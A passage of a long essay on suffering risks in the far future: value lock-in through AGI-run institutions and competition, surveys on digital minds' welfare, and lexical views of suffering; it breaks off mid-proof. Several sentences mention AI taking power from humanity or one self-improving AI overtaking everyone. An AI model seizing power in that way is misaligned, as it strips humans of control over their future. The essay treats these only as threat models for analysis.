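The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he prefers the title's term to "lock-in". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, and some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change society at any time but never want to. Defining it as any state that will probably last also has problems, because that might include a good society that simply continued for thousands of years and leave out one stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust. He looks instead for effects that could easily not have happened,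 that last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be. In a note to Forethought's collected edition, he adds that "lock-in" confused people who read his drafts.

### Rulers who won't change and rivals who can't

In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson complained that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* mixed up two ways values might stop changing. Someone with fixed values could take over the world and prevent anyone from departing from them. Alternatively, if nobody takes over, competition in stable surroundings could make the fittest values the most common and keep them so.

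The distressed accountants could remain distressed for a very long time under either a ruler or competition. A ruler might keep them that way out of indifference or a desire for cheap accounting, but a single change of mind could free them. Under competition, even if every owner hated the practice, ending it would take an enforceable agreement among nearly all of them.

One situation can also lead to the other. Assadi points out that even if people later stop competing and choose their future, competition may already have changed what they want. If a century of rivalry has left only owners who don't care about distress, a world government they set up could keep the distress going without any competitive pressure. So ending competition would help the accountants only if it happened early enough, or if the winners could still change their minds.

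### How a ruler could hold values fixed

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But it's easier to destroy a set of values than to preserve one, because rulers die and their successors disagree with them. MacAskill describes four technologies that might remove these limits.

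Institutions run by AGI could outlast their founders. Suppose a government that dominates the world wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't. It also stores copies of the AGI in several places. If it uses five sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost copies every year, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. Since an AI that keeps learning may change, the government reloads the original from time to time to check the later versions. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

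Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way. Each would have to verify that the other's police and military machines were loyal to the treaty. That would require reading an AI's goals from its inner workings, which nobody can do reliably yet.

A perfect copy would also preserve its founders' mistakes. If the founders banned cruelty to humans and animals but never thought about digital minds, the original AGI would have to guess what they would have wanted. It might extend the ban to digital minds or decide that the ban didn't cover software, and either decision could last as long as the constitution.

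Death would also no longer limit a dictator's rule if she could live indefinitely or copy herself. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him very closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who expected to live indefinitely would also have a selfish reason to entrench her power, since she would be there to enjoy it. MacAskill thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and so more likely to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. On a large enough scale, this would be an agential s-risk, and it would not end when the dictator defeated her rivals.

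Rulers could design successors who agreed with them, so their values could outlast them. If most new minds are AIs, their makers will be able to choose what the AIs want. This could keep values from changing even without a dictator, because each generation could make the next one share its morality. If slaveholding societies had been able to do this, their descendants might still approve of slavery.

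People might also modify themselves. A religious zealot could make himself permanently certain that his religion was true, and a party member could make her loyalty irrevocable to prove it was sincere. Some changes would be self-preserving, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire. I worry more about a less dramatic case, in which a ruler who found reports of suffering upsetting removed her own distress and left the suffering as it was.

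*On the prospects of longtermism*, an article in *Bioethics*, accepts that values could lock in but doubts that concern for the long-term future will be one of them while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. It adds that harm is easier to cause than benefit, so self-interested actions will tend to harm others. If this is right, the values most likely to last are self-interested ones, which give very little weight to the suffering of distant workers.

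### Subjects who approve

MacAskill thinks most subjects of a permanent dictatorship would be much more likely to endorse the regime, because someone would have designed them to, than to secretly hate it, as people usually imagine. If their design made the ruler certain that nobody would ever rebel, the ruler wouldn't need to watch anyone.

These subjects might or might not be suffering, because approving of a life is different from enjoying it. A marathon runner can be in a lot of pain and still want to finish the race. A digital accountant could want above all to serve its owner, be distressed whenever a task was unfinished, and still refuse an offer to change. Another could be just as loyal and enjoy every hour of its work. If asked, both would say they approved of their lives, so their answers would not show which one was suffering.

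Philosophers disagree about the first accountant. Some think pain is bad only if the one who feels it minds, and they could say that the accountant isn't suffering if it really doesn't mind. Others think the feeling itself is bad, so the accountant's approval makes no difference. On their view, a galaxy full of such workers could be an s-risk even if every worker wanted things to stay as they were.

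A ruler who wants loyal subjects has a reason to remove their wish to rebel but no similar reason to remove their pain. She might still remove the pain if it were useless and easy to remove. But a regime whose subjects were designed to approve of it would be harder to change whether or not they suffered, since they wouldn't demand anything better and outsiders might believe them when they said they approved.

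### Holding on for longer and longer

MacAskill argues that a regime could become permanent even if it lacks the means to last forever at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. If they use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 years to secure another 40, they may never lose power. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A note in Forethought's edition works out what lasting forever would require. Let h(s) be the regime's risk of falling per year at time s. The probability that it survives until time t is

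S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risks of ending, added up over all future time, have a finite total. This requires the yearly risk to fall faster than 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed.

MacAskill's example may not meet this condition. Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in the first 10 years, then, if it survives, 10 per cent in the next 20, 10 per cent in the next 40 and so on. The yearly risk falls roughly in inverse proportion to the regime's age. The regime is certain to fall eventually, but it has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting a million years and a 6 per cent chance of lasting a billion. If the risk were 10 per cent in every decade, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about one in 38,000.

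If the regime also gets better at protecting itself, so that its risk of falling starts at 10 per cent in the first stage and halves in each later one, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. Its survival therefore depends heavily on whether rulers can keep reducing every serious risk to their power, or whether some risk, such as a split among the rulers, stays roughly constant.

### When invention ends

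New technology has often disrupted regimes. Such disruption would stop at technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can. Rulers would then have less to fear. The end of invention would also matter if nobody ruled.

It would remove the protection against selection that Assadi argues rapid change now provides. Suppose one worker in 1,000 belongs to a distressed type that grows 1 percentage point faster per year than the contented type. The distressed type would make up 99 per cent of the population after about 1,150 years. But if a new invention reverses the advantage every 50 years, the ratio of distressed to contented workers repeatedly rises by about 65 per cent and then falls back to where it started.

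After the last such invention, nothing reverses the advantage. Even an advantage of a hundredth of a percentage point would take the distressed type to 99 per cent in about 115,000 years, which is short on a cosmic scale. Differences far too small for any firm to notice today could eventually determine how nearly all workers felt. A government that banned invention early but allowed competition to continue could have the same effect at a lower level of technology.

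The same arithmetic would remove pain that was even slightly wasteful, so the outcome would depend on whether the most productive possible minds would suffer. There might also be no single winner. If one type beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first, the population could cycle among them forever.

In a comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his 2025 essay, a reader objects that several immortal powers with conflicting values would still be subject to natural selection, so the future would be no more fixed than the evolution of life on Earth, though it might change at a different speed. This is a good objection to the idea that immortality alone would fix the future, but selection could fix it too. If competition led to the same result from almost any starting point, that result would be very persistent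 but hardly path-dependent. Little that people did beforehand would matter in the long run unless it ended the competition.

Selection might stop early if powers couldn't take territory from one another. MacAskill thinks star systems would more likely than not be easier to defend than to conquer, though he isn't confident. According to his notes in Forethought's edition, an attacker would have to move resources across many light years, and the defenders would probably see them coming. The defenders could keep moving their resources at random, so the attacker would only know where they had been years before. They could also surround their system with dust, because a ship travelling near light speed would set off powerful explosions when it hit the grains.

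Secure owners would be free to treat their workers well. But a ruler whose star system was full of suffering minds would be just as secure, and nobody could rescue those minds by force. MacAskill notes that a strong defence wouldn't by itself amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread between systems. Rescuers might have to rely on persuasion, which a ruler could block by controlling what her subjects heard or by designing them not to listen.

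### Hanson's objections

Hanson doubts that anyone could hold values fixed for so long. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values still change a great deal. People also change over their lifetimes. Software can in principle last forever, but people keep revising it, and it tends to stop working properly over time. Hanson also argues that immortality doesn't lead to domination, because bacteria compete fiercely even though biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal. Only one of MacAskill's scenarios seems remotely adequate to Hanson, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he is sceptical of it.

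The 2025 essay answers the first point by arguing that firms drift partly because their staff change and nobody can bring back the founders to settle disputes, whereas an AGI institution could store its founders' intentions and consult them. Assadi likewise thinks it may be possible to return AGI systems to an earlier state if their goals drift. This makes stable values more plausible than they would seem from the history of firms and nations. But nobody has built such an institution, and the stored intentions might not help much if the people in charge no longer wanted to consult them.

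MacAskill also describes routes that don't need a single AI to take over. If AI makes technology improve faster and faster, a country or alliance with a small lead could become far stronger than all the others. Or each country could lock in its own values within its borders. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball still comes to rest. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it isn't evidence that history is settling down.

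Hanson also objects that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would still have to compete with expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. Assadi credits Finnveden with a similar observation, that the coordination problem recurs whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

This is a good objection to the word "forever", but it does little to rule out an s-risk. On Newberry's figures, the Milky Way alone could support about 10⁴¹ digital lives of a century each in a billion years. That is only a thousandth of the trillion years he assumes, but the suffering in those lives should be compared only with other suffering that people can influence. If aliens took over after a billion years, people today could influence little of what came later. If star systems are easy to defend, the aliens might not be able to take over at all.

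### The dilemma of central power

A central power could stop competition from producing suffering, but it could also lock in values that ignore suffering. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His ideal is a "long reflection", in which a safe and stable world spends perhaps many centuries debating what a good society would be before it does anything irreversible. He also suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

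Hanson replies that any power strong enough to enforce this could cause the lock-in MacAskill fears, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central control than under competition. He also suspects that many people favour central control because they are sure their own values are best and fear those values would lose a fair contest. He exempts MacAskill, who is less certain that today's popular values are right.

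The dilemma remains even if the central power enforces only one rule, such as a ban on creating minds in severe distress. It would still have to inspect every large computer and overpower anyone who refused. Once it could do that, it could enforce almost any other rule, including one that kept it in power.

Whether the central power is worth the risk depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose unchecked competition has a 3 per cent chance of leading to vast and lasting suffering. Suppose also that a central power has a 20 per cent chance of locking in values that ignore suffering, and that such values lead to the same outcome in a quarter of cases. The central power's risk is then 5 per cent, so competition is safer. If safeguards cut the chance of locking in such values to 8 per cent, the risk falls to 2 per cent and the central power becomes the safer option.

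In a later essay in Forethought's collection, MacAskill recommends making new global institutions explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about how to govern space. He also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no small group controls all of it. These ideas seem sensible, but an expiry date helps only if someone can enforce it. Like the rulers in his example, a temporary government might use its ten years in power to secure another twenty.

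The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that even if people learn to make AI do exactly what they intend, values such as preventing suffering may be inherently less competitive than "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake. People might therefore have to trade off goodness, control and competition against one another. A commenter on his talk guesses that leaving locust-like values unchecked would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, but adds that serious countermeasures would be necessary if star systems were hard to defend. The estimate reflects the commenter's own values, and someone who gave more weight to suffering might estimate a much larger loss.

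### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either +10 or −10, with equal probability, so the variance is 100. It would fall by a third if events by 2100 made one of these outcomes about 79 per cent likely. The expected fall would also be a third if this century had a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise settled nothing.

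MacAskill attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. The estimate is his personal judgement, not derived from a model, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. The estimate also depends heavily on when AGI arrives. In 2025 he cited forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. In Forethought's summary he gives more than a one in three chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, will begin within ten years.

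Even if the estimate is right, a fall in variance doesn't make the future better or worse on average. Variance would fall if a dictator with no concern for suffering took permanent control, and also if the world agreed on a lasting, enforceable ban on creating minds that suffer.

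## How likely such futures are

Nobody has watched a civilisation settle space, so we have no records like those insurers use to work out how often houses burn down. Estimates of how likely s-risks are have to rely on models, on analogies such as early farming and broiler chickens, and on the judgement of people who have thought about the subject.

One way to estimate the likelihood is to give each of the four links in the argument from competition a probability, assuming that the earlier links hold, and multiply them. If each gets 50 per cent, the product is about 6 per cent. At 20 per cent each it is 0.16 per cent, and at 10 per cent each it is 0.01 per cent. Reasonable people could defend any of these values, so estimates can differ by a factor of more than 600. Dictatorship, threats and other routes would add to the total probability. Crawford's deep uncertainty about whether the future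 will be good seems just as appropriate here.

Most of the published debate is about a related question, which is whether the future will contain more good than bad.

### The case for optimism

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz asked whether preventing human extinction would make the long-term future better. They began by imagining that people, farm animals and wild animals spread through space much as they live now. In their model, the future is good if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals much more weight, so an insect with a millionth of a person's neurons would count for a thousandth of a person instead of a millionth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put little trust in either result, partly because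 they were extrapolating from 200 years of industrial history to hundreds of millions of years.

Their main argument is that powerful beings are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we would want after careful reflection, because a mind could want so many other things. Such beings might instead want what we would, or something unrelated. A ruler who wants as many cathedrals as possible is easier to imagine than one who wants as much misery as possible. Most people today also wish others well more often than they wish them harm.

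Technology makes it easier to act on good wishes. Someone who finds a badly injured stranger can now call an ambulance instead of carrying him home and nursing him. Brauner and Grosse-Holz grant that technology also makes it easier to do harm, but they expect powerful beings to put far more effort into making others happy than into making them miserable.

DiGiovanni replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021 that the future could be terrible even if hardly anyone wanted suffering. They had accepted that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects, but DiGiovanni thinks they underestimated how large such effects could be. Someone in 1921 might have predicted that moral progress would prevent any great increase in the suffering people cause, and factory farming would have proved them badly wrong. DiGiovanni also expects the values that survive to favour spreading life. People with such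 values could sincerely try to help others and still increase extreme suffering by creating so many more beings.

Anthis (2022) argues in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* that the suffering of farmed and wild animals can support either optimism or pessimism about the future. Hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer, which suggests that human intentions are mostly good. But people could end factory farming and choose not to, so good intentions may do little to prevent suffering. Anthis is also cautious about moral progress, because most of it has benefited a narrow range of beings and it may not extend to minds very unlike ours.

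Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that happiness created on purpose could outweigh suffering that arises as a side effect. Workers built for output would feel good or bad only incidentally, whereas minds built to be happy could produce far more happiness from the same resources. Suppose 99 per cent of resources go to workers who suffer 5 units per unit of energy, and 1 per cent go to minds who enjoy 1,000. The workers' suffering comes to 4.95 and the other minds' happiness to 10, about twice as much.

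This depends on someone choosing to build the happy minds, and on what counts as a good life. DiGiovanni points out that many people who write about the long-term future think a good world needs a combination of things, such as pleasure, friendship, knowledge and freedom. Pain seems bad on its own. If both claims are right, a future that fell slightly short of the ideal could contain little of value and a great deal of suffering.

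Even if the optimists are right about the total, an s-risk could still occur. In the example, the 4.95 units of suffering remain however happy the other minds are. The optimists' argument is a reason to think a mostly miserable future is less likely, but a much weaker reason to think a mostly happy future won't contain an enormous number of miserable workers.

### Who might settle space instead

Someone who expects humans to do more harm than good by settling space might still prefer that to the alternatives. If humans died out, another species could evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens could settle the regions humans would have reached. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think humans would probably do better by our standards than either, since those standards depend partly on human brains and cultures.

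DiGiovanni works out how much better humans would have to do. Let H be the expected harm from human settlement, p the chance that others settle the same territory if humans die out, and x the number of times worse their settlement would be. Human survival is the lesser evil if

H < p × xH, or x > 1/p

If p is 25 per cent, the others would have to be more than four times as bad. They would probably arrive millions of years later and reach less of the universe, so they would have to be even worse than that. DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence shows they would be that bad. Humans have learned to care about strangers and, to some extent, about animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. With only one technological species to study, we can't tell whether that record is better or worse than usual.

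Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, giving reasons why reducing the risk of extinction could be harmful in expectation. None of this justifies trying to cause extinction. DiGiovanni argues strongly against trying, because it would betray people with other values, discredit efforts to reduce suffering, and risk a catastrophe that left survivors in a more dangerous world.

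Anthis lists the arguments on both sides, scores the strength of each, and combines the scores in several ways. About 30 per cent of these methods give a highly negative average, 40 per cent a weakly negative one and 30 per cent a weakly positive one, and almost none give a highly positive one. The first figure is a share of methods applied to subjective scores, not a 30 per cent chance of a terrible future. Anthis advises readers to be very sceptical of all such estimates.

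### What experts expect of digital minds

The most direct expert forecasts concern digital minds. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience. They asked respondents to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly their lives can go.

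Respondents gave a median probability of 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent that they will ever be created. Their median probability that the first one will be created was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

The groups disagreed considerably. For 2040, the median estimate was about 50 per cent among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion, but it is a little worrying that the professionals at prediction gave the lowest estimate.

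For the welfare question, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. They rated the expected net welfare of all digital minds ten years later, from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Among the 52 who answered, the median was 5 and the average 4.4. A fifth, or about ten people, expected net welfare to be negative.

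The optimistic respondents thought that companies might design digital minds to be happy, perhaps because happy ones would work or sell better, and that such minds might be able to change themselves to avoid distress. The pessimists expected owners to neglect or mistreat them and give them monotonous work. Some also worried that training might use intense punishment signals. Mostly the same considerations left Bostrom unable to say whether an economy of emulations would be close to paradise or full of misery, and the respondents had no measurements that he lacked.

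They also expected very fast growth. The median forecast was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion within ten. If 1 per cent of that later capacity belonged to miserable minds, they would have the capacity of 10 billion people, more than are alive today. Every respondent who chose 5 could still be right if the other 99 per cent were happy enough.

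Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Most respondents had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the online forum LessWrong, where people often take the idea seriously. These communities may spread exaggerated beliefs, or people may join them after thinking carefully about the subject, and Caviola and Saad can't tell which. They cite a larger survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience were fairly similar, at 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100.

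Respondents to a 2026 survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, which was mainly about consciousness in infants, seem to have been less confident about conscious AI than Caviola and Saad's. When asked which groups have some conscious members, only 6 per cent selected current AI systems and 39 per cent selected future ones, according to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026). The question had no option for being unsure, so someone who thought conscious AI 40 per cent likely would probably have left it out, but someone who thought it 73 per cent likely would probably have included it.

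Neither survey asked about s-risks. The welfare question covers one decade, but an s-risk would probably need conditions that last far longer. Setting the threshold at a human's capacity also leaves out simpler minds, which might be far more numerous and easier to overlook.

### Whether the worst futures dominate

Several writers on s-risks think that most expected suffering comes from a small number of very bad futures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider it plausible that most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious rulers.

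Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance of a typical future with 1 unit of suffering, and a 1 per cent chance of a bad one with 1,000 units. The typical future contributes 0.99 units of expected suffering and the bad one contributes 10, about ten times as much. Halving the chance of the bad future would therefore prevent about 5 expected units, while removing all suffering from the typical future would prevent less than 1.

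If the possibilities are spread this way, a forecast of the most likely outcome can miss most of what matters. Caviola and Saad asked mainly for medians, and they note that a low median is consistent with a high average. A respondent who was 99 per cent sure of the typical future would give a median of 1 unit, but her expected amount would be about 11.

However, the result depends heavily on the 1 per cent probability. At 0.1 per cent, the bad future contributes about as much as all the typical ones combined, and at 0.01 per cent, about a tenth as much. The models, analogies and surveys cannot show which of these probabilities is right.

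The example also uses only two levels of suffering. With many levels, it matters whether probability falls more slowly than suffering rises. If futures ten times as bad are always five times less likely, each step up in severity adds twice as much expected suffering as the one before, so the very worst futures account for most of the total. If they are 20 times less likely, each step adds half as much. People can usually estimate this pattern for earthquakes, because small ones are common enough to show how quickly the numbers fall as size increases, but there are no small s-risks to plot in the same way.

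The conclusion of DiGiovanni's argument about wildlife depends on a tiny probability. He supposes that human survival has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to wildlife on a million planets like Earth, or to simulations on the same scale. He concludes that survival would cause more expected suffering for wild animals than extinction, even though surviving humans might reduce such suffering on Earth. But a one-in-a-million chance of a million planets amounts to one extra Earth in expectation. If wildlife lasted equally long everywhere, that would exactly cancel the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering here. His conclusion holds if people would end only part of that suffering, but a probability ten times lower could reverse it.

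This also affects what counts as an s-risk under the newer definition, which compares the suffering an event would cause with expected future suffering. In the two-future example, expected suffering is about 11 units. A disaster that doubled the suffering in a typical future would add 1 unit, or about 9 per cent. If the worst future were impossible, the same disaster would add 100 per cent. So people who disagree about unlikely but terrible futures may disagree about whether an ordinary disaster is an s-risk.

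### Acting without knowing the effects

Even someone who knew how likely these futures were might not know how to change the odds. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and some cases of it are harmless. A woman who stops to tie her shoelace may delay a stranger, change which child he later conceives, and so change who lives a thousand years from now. But she has no more reason to expect a bad result from stopping than from walking on, so she can ignore these distant effects.

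The harder cases have good reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Suppose she works on preventing pandemics that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that survivors of such a disaster might have worse values and build dangerous technology in a hurry, so preventing it should improve the long-term future. DiGiovanni accepts that a disaster could damage cooperation and make people less humane. But a disaster might also slightly lower the chance that anyone ever settles space, which matters a great deal to someone who thinks settlement would be catastrophic. These effects don't cancel just because nobody knows their sizes. Saving lives is still an excellent reason to prevent a pandemic, but she may not be able to say how preventing it would affect s-risks.

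The idea of persistent states partly resolves this objection, because she would need to foresee only how her work affects which persistent state the world enters. Lock-in could create such a state, perhaps within decades.

That makes the problem smaller, but an action can affect the chances of two bad states at once. Suppose a treaty makes a permanent arms race 1 percentage point less likely and a permanent dictatorship 0.5 points more likely. If an arms race has a 10 per cent chance of producing an s-risk and a dictatorship has a 30 per cent chance, the treaty removes 0.1 points of risk and adds 0.15, so it raises the risk overall. If the chance for a dictatorship is 15 per cent, the treaty adds only 0.075 points and lowers the risk overall. The treaty's drafters could therefore predict its political effects perfectly and still not know whether to sign it. The reply also fails if the state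 doesn't last, or if competition would lead to the same result from any starting point.

Another response is to keep humanity alive and leave the hard decisions to wiser descendants. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this has only a little value, because indifferent descendants wouldn't refrain from settling space, and those kind and well coordinated enough to refrain would probably have settled it fairly humanely. In one of their models, the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of falling between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option to refrain adds only 0.07. Anthis adds that the option may not last, because nobody could easily call back self-copying probes once they had left for other stars.

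DiGiovanni agrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz that more cooperation between powerful groups would probably help, although they disagree about much else. Cooperation should reduce the risk of war and of careless races to build new technology, and neither benefit depends on whether settling space would be good. Their agreement is less helpful for choosing a particular policy, because a world government and a treaty among rivals are both forms of cooperation but could lead to very different persistent states.

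## Whether suffering can be outweighed by other goods

Two people could agree on every forecast about the far future and still disagree about whether it will be good. Suppose again that workers built for output suffer 4.95 units in total, while minds built to be happy enjoy 10 units of happiness. Someone who subtracts the suffering from the happiness will think this future is good, but others will disagree if they think no amount of happiness makes up for the workers' misery.

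### Four rules for ranking outcomes

Let S be all the suffering in an outcome, and let H be all the happiness and any other goods, such as friendship and knowledge. Philosophers have combined S and H in four main ways.

| Rule | Value of this future |
|---|---|
| H − S | +5.05 |
| H − kS, here with k = 3 | −4.85 |
| No H compensates for suffering beyond a threshold | Bad if any worker's suffering passes the threshold |
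| Only S counts | −4.95 |

Classical utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham onwards, measure value as happiness minus suffering (H − S). Other views use H − kS, with k above 1, so it takes k units of happiness to make up for each unit of suffering. This future is bad if k is above about 2. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* lists Jamie Mayerfeld, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist among the philosophers who defend views of this type. Thomas Hurka has also argued that a pain is a greater evil than an equally intense pleasure is a good.

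On a lexical view, there is some suffering that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh. Vinding (2022) describes several versions of this view in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*. Knutsson finds it plausible that no good can counterbalance certain forms of torture, and reports that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius held a similar view.

Absolute negative utilitarians count only suffering, and think the right act is whichever leads to the least of it. Teo Ajantaival's *Minimalist Axiologies* describes a broader family of views, on which one outcome is better than another only if it contains less of what is bad, such as suffering or violence. Friendship can still matter a great deal on these views, for instance because it relieves loneliness, but it has no separate value that could outweigh anyone's pain.

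The first two rules require measuring H and S on the same scale. Ord argues in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that this is a serious problem for H − kS. If we define a unit of suffering as the amount that is morally as bad as a unit of happiness is good, then k must equal 1. If we instead treat a pain and a pleasure as equal in size when having both leaves a person's wellbeing unchanged, then k = 3 is coherent, but it gives her pain three times the weight it has in her own life. Knutsson replies that people who use H − S need a common scale just as much, which seems right.

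### From torment to mild aches

The best-known objection to thresholds is the sequence argument. Suppose one person suffers for a year at intensity 100, on a scale where 1 is a mild ache and 100 is torment. It seems worse for ten people to suffer for a year at 99, which feels almost the same, and worse still for 100 people to suffer for a year at 98. After 99 such steps, 10⁹⁹ people have a mild ache for a year. If each outcome is worse than the one before, these aches are worse than one person's year of torment.

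Ord extends the argument to happiness. Suppose suffering at each intensity is at most twice as bad as suffering at the next one down. The year of torment is then at most 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) times as bad as a year of mild aching. If one happy year makes up for a year of aching, that many happy years make up for the torment. Any other finite factors would also give a finite number of happy years, because the product of 99 finite numbers is finite.

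Ord argues that anyone who thinks no happiness could make up for the torment must therefore accept one of three claims: a tiny increase in intensity makes suffering infinitely worse, one extra pinprick makes things infinitely worse, or extra happiness eventually stops adding value. He finds all three strange, though he can imagine someone accepting one.

### What the lexical replies give up

The philosopher Justin Klocksiem accepts a sharp break between discomfort and "genuine pain", so that no amount of discomfort is as bad as some genuine pain. Vinding points out that nearly everyone already accepts that no number of neutral moments is as bad as one slightly unpleasant moment, which is a break of the same kind. He suggests that extreme suffering might likewise add a new dimension of badness, perhaps because a different brain circuit becomes active.

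But mild aches, unlike neutral moments, each add something, so Klocksiem needs to explain why no number of them adds up to enough. He also has to place the break between two experiences that feel almost the same.

Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses a result proved by the philosophers Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to show how to avoid a break of that kind. Consider a sequence that runs from a stubbed toe to one second of torture, then two seconds, then three. Suppose enough stubbed toes are worse than one second of torture, enough one-second tortures are worse than a two-second one, and enough two-second tortures are worse than a three-second one. It can still be true that no number of stubbed toes is as bad as three seconds of torture.

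If a million stubbed toes are worse than one second of torture, three million should be worse than three separate seconds. Vinding's example requires us to deny this, so the badness of a second of torture has to depend on how many other seconds there are. In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also conclude that such a sequence of intensities must still contain a weaker kind of break, between two neighbouring levels where some number of the worse pains is worse than any number of the milder ones.

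Another reply is to give each additional mild pain less weight. If the first ache has a badness of 1 and each later one counts half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 2, so a torment with a badness of 10 is worse than any number of aches. But the hundredth person's ache then counts for almost nothing, though it hurts as much as the first. Vinding suggests that later aches could count fully when compared with other aches, and for less only when compared with torment.

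Knutsson describes a similar limit on the value of happiness. If that value can never exceed a million units, no amount of happiness can make up for two million units of suffering, but enough happiness can still make up for half a million. The drawback is that, near the limit, making another person very happy hardly improves the world.

Knutsson also rejects the assumption that a threshold must be sharp. A man can go bald without any single hair making the difference. Similarly, it could be true to degree 0.01 that suffering at intensity 100 is worse than any amount at intensity 99, and so on down the scale. In one of Vinding's toy models these degrees add up, so the claim is completely true for intensities 100 steps apart. This fits the way people hesitate over close comparisons better than a sharp threshold does. But a claim that is true to degree 0.01 gives little guidance to someone who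 has to choose between torment for one person and slightly milder torment for a thousand.

Lexical views also have trouble with risk, as the philosopher Michael Huemer has argued. If no number of aches is as bad as one torment, it may seem that we should let everyone ache forever to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of torment. Defenders can say that we should ignore very small chances, but then they have to specify how small a chance must be before we can ignore it.

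Opponents of thresholds also face problems, because they have to accept that enough mild aches are worse than any torture, which many people find unbelievable. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views* argues that sequences of good lives cause closely parallel problems for lexical views and for views on which quantity can always replace quality, so they give us little reason to prefer views of the second kind.

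### Mogensen's "The Weight of Suffering"

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold from principles that don't mention one between suffering and happiness. His argument concerns whole lives. A tortured life is extremely bad, and a lousy life is almost but not quite worth living. He starts from five principles:

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
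- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Separability: adding the same people to both populations never changes which is better.
- Priority of torture: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- Outweighing: however many good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the change one for the worse, even if the bad lives are only lousy.

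He first shows that a single tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose ten tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy lives, but one tortured life is no worse than 1,000 lousy lives. By separability, we can replace the ten tortured lives one at a time with 1,000 lousy lives each, without improving the population. The ten tortured lives are then no worse than 10,000 lousy ones, which contradicts the first assumption.

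Now let X be the existing population and Y any number of good lives, and let ≻ mean "is better than". By the outweighing principle, there is some number n for which

X ≻ X + Y + n lousy lives

One tortured life is worse than n lousy lives, so by separability

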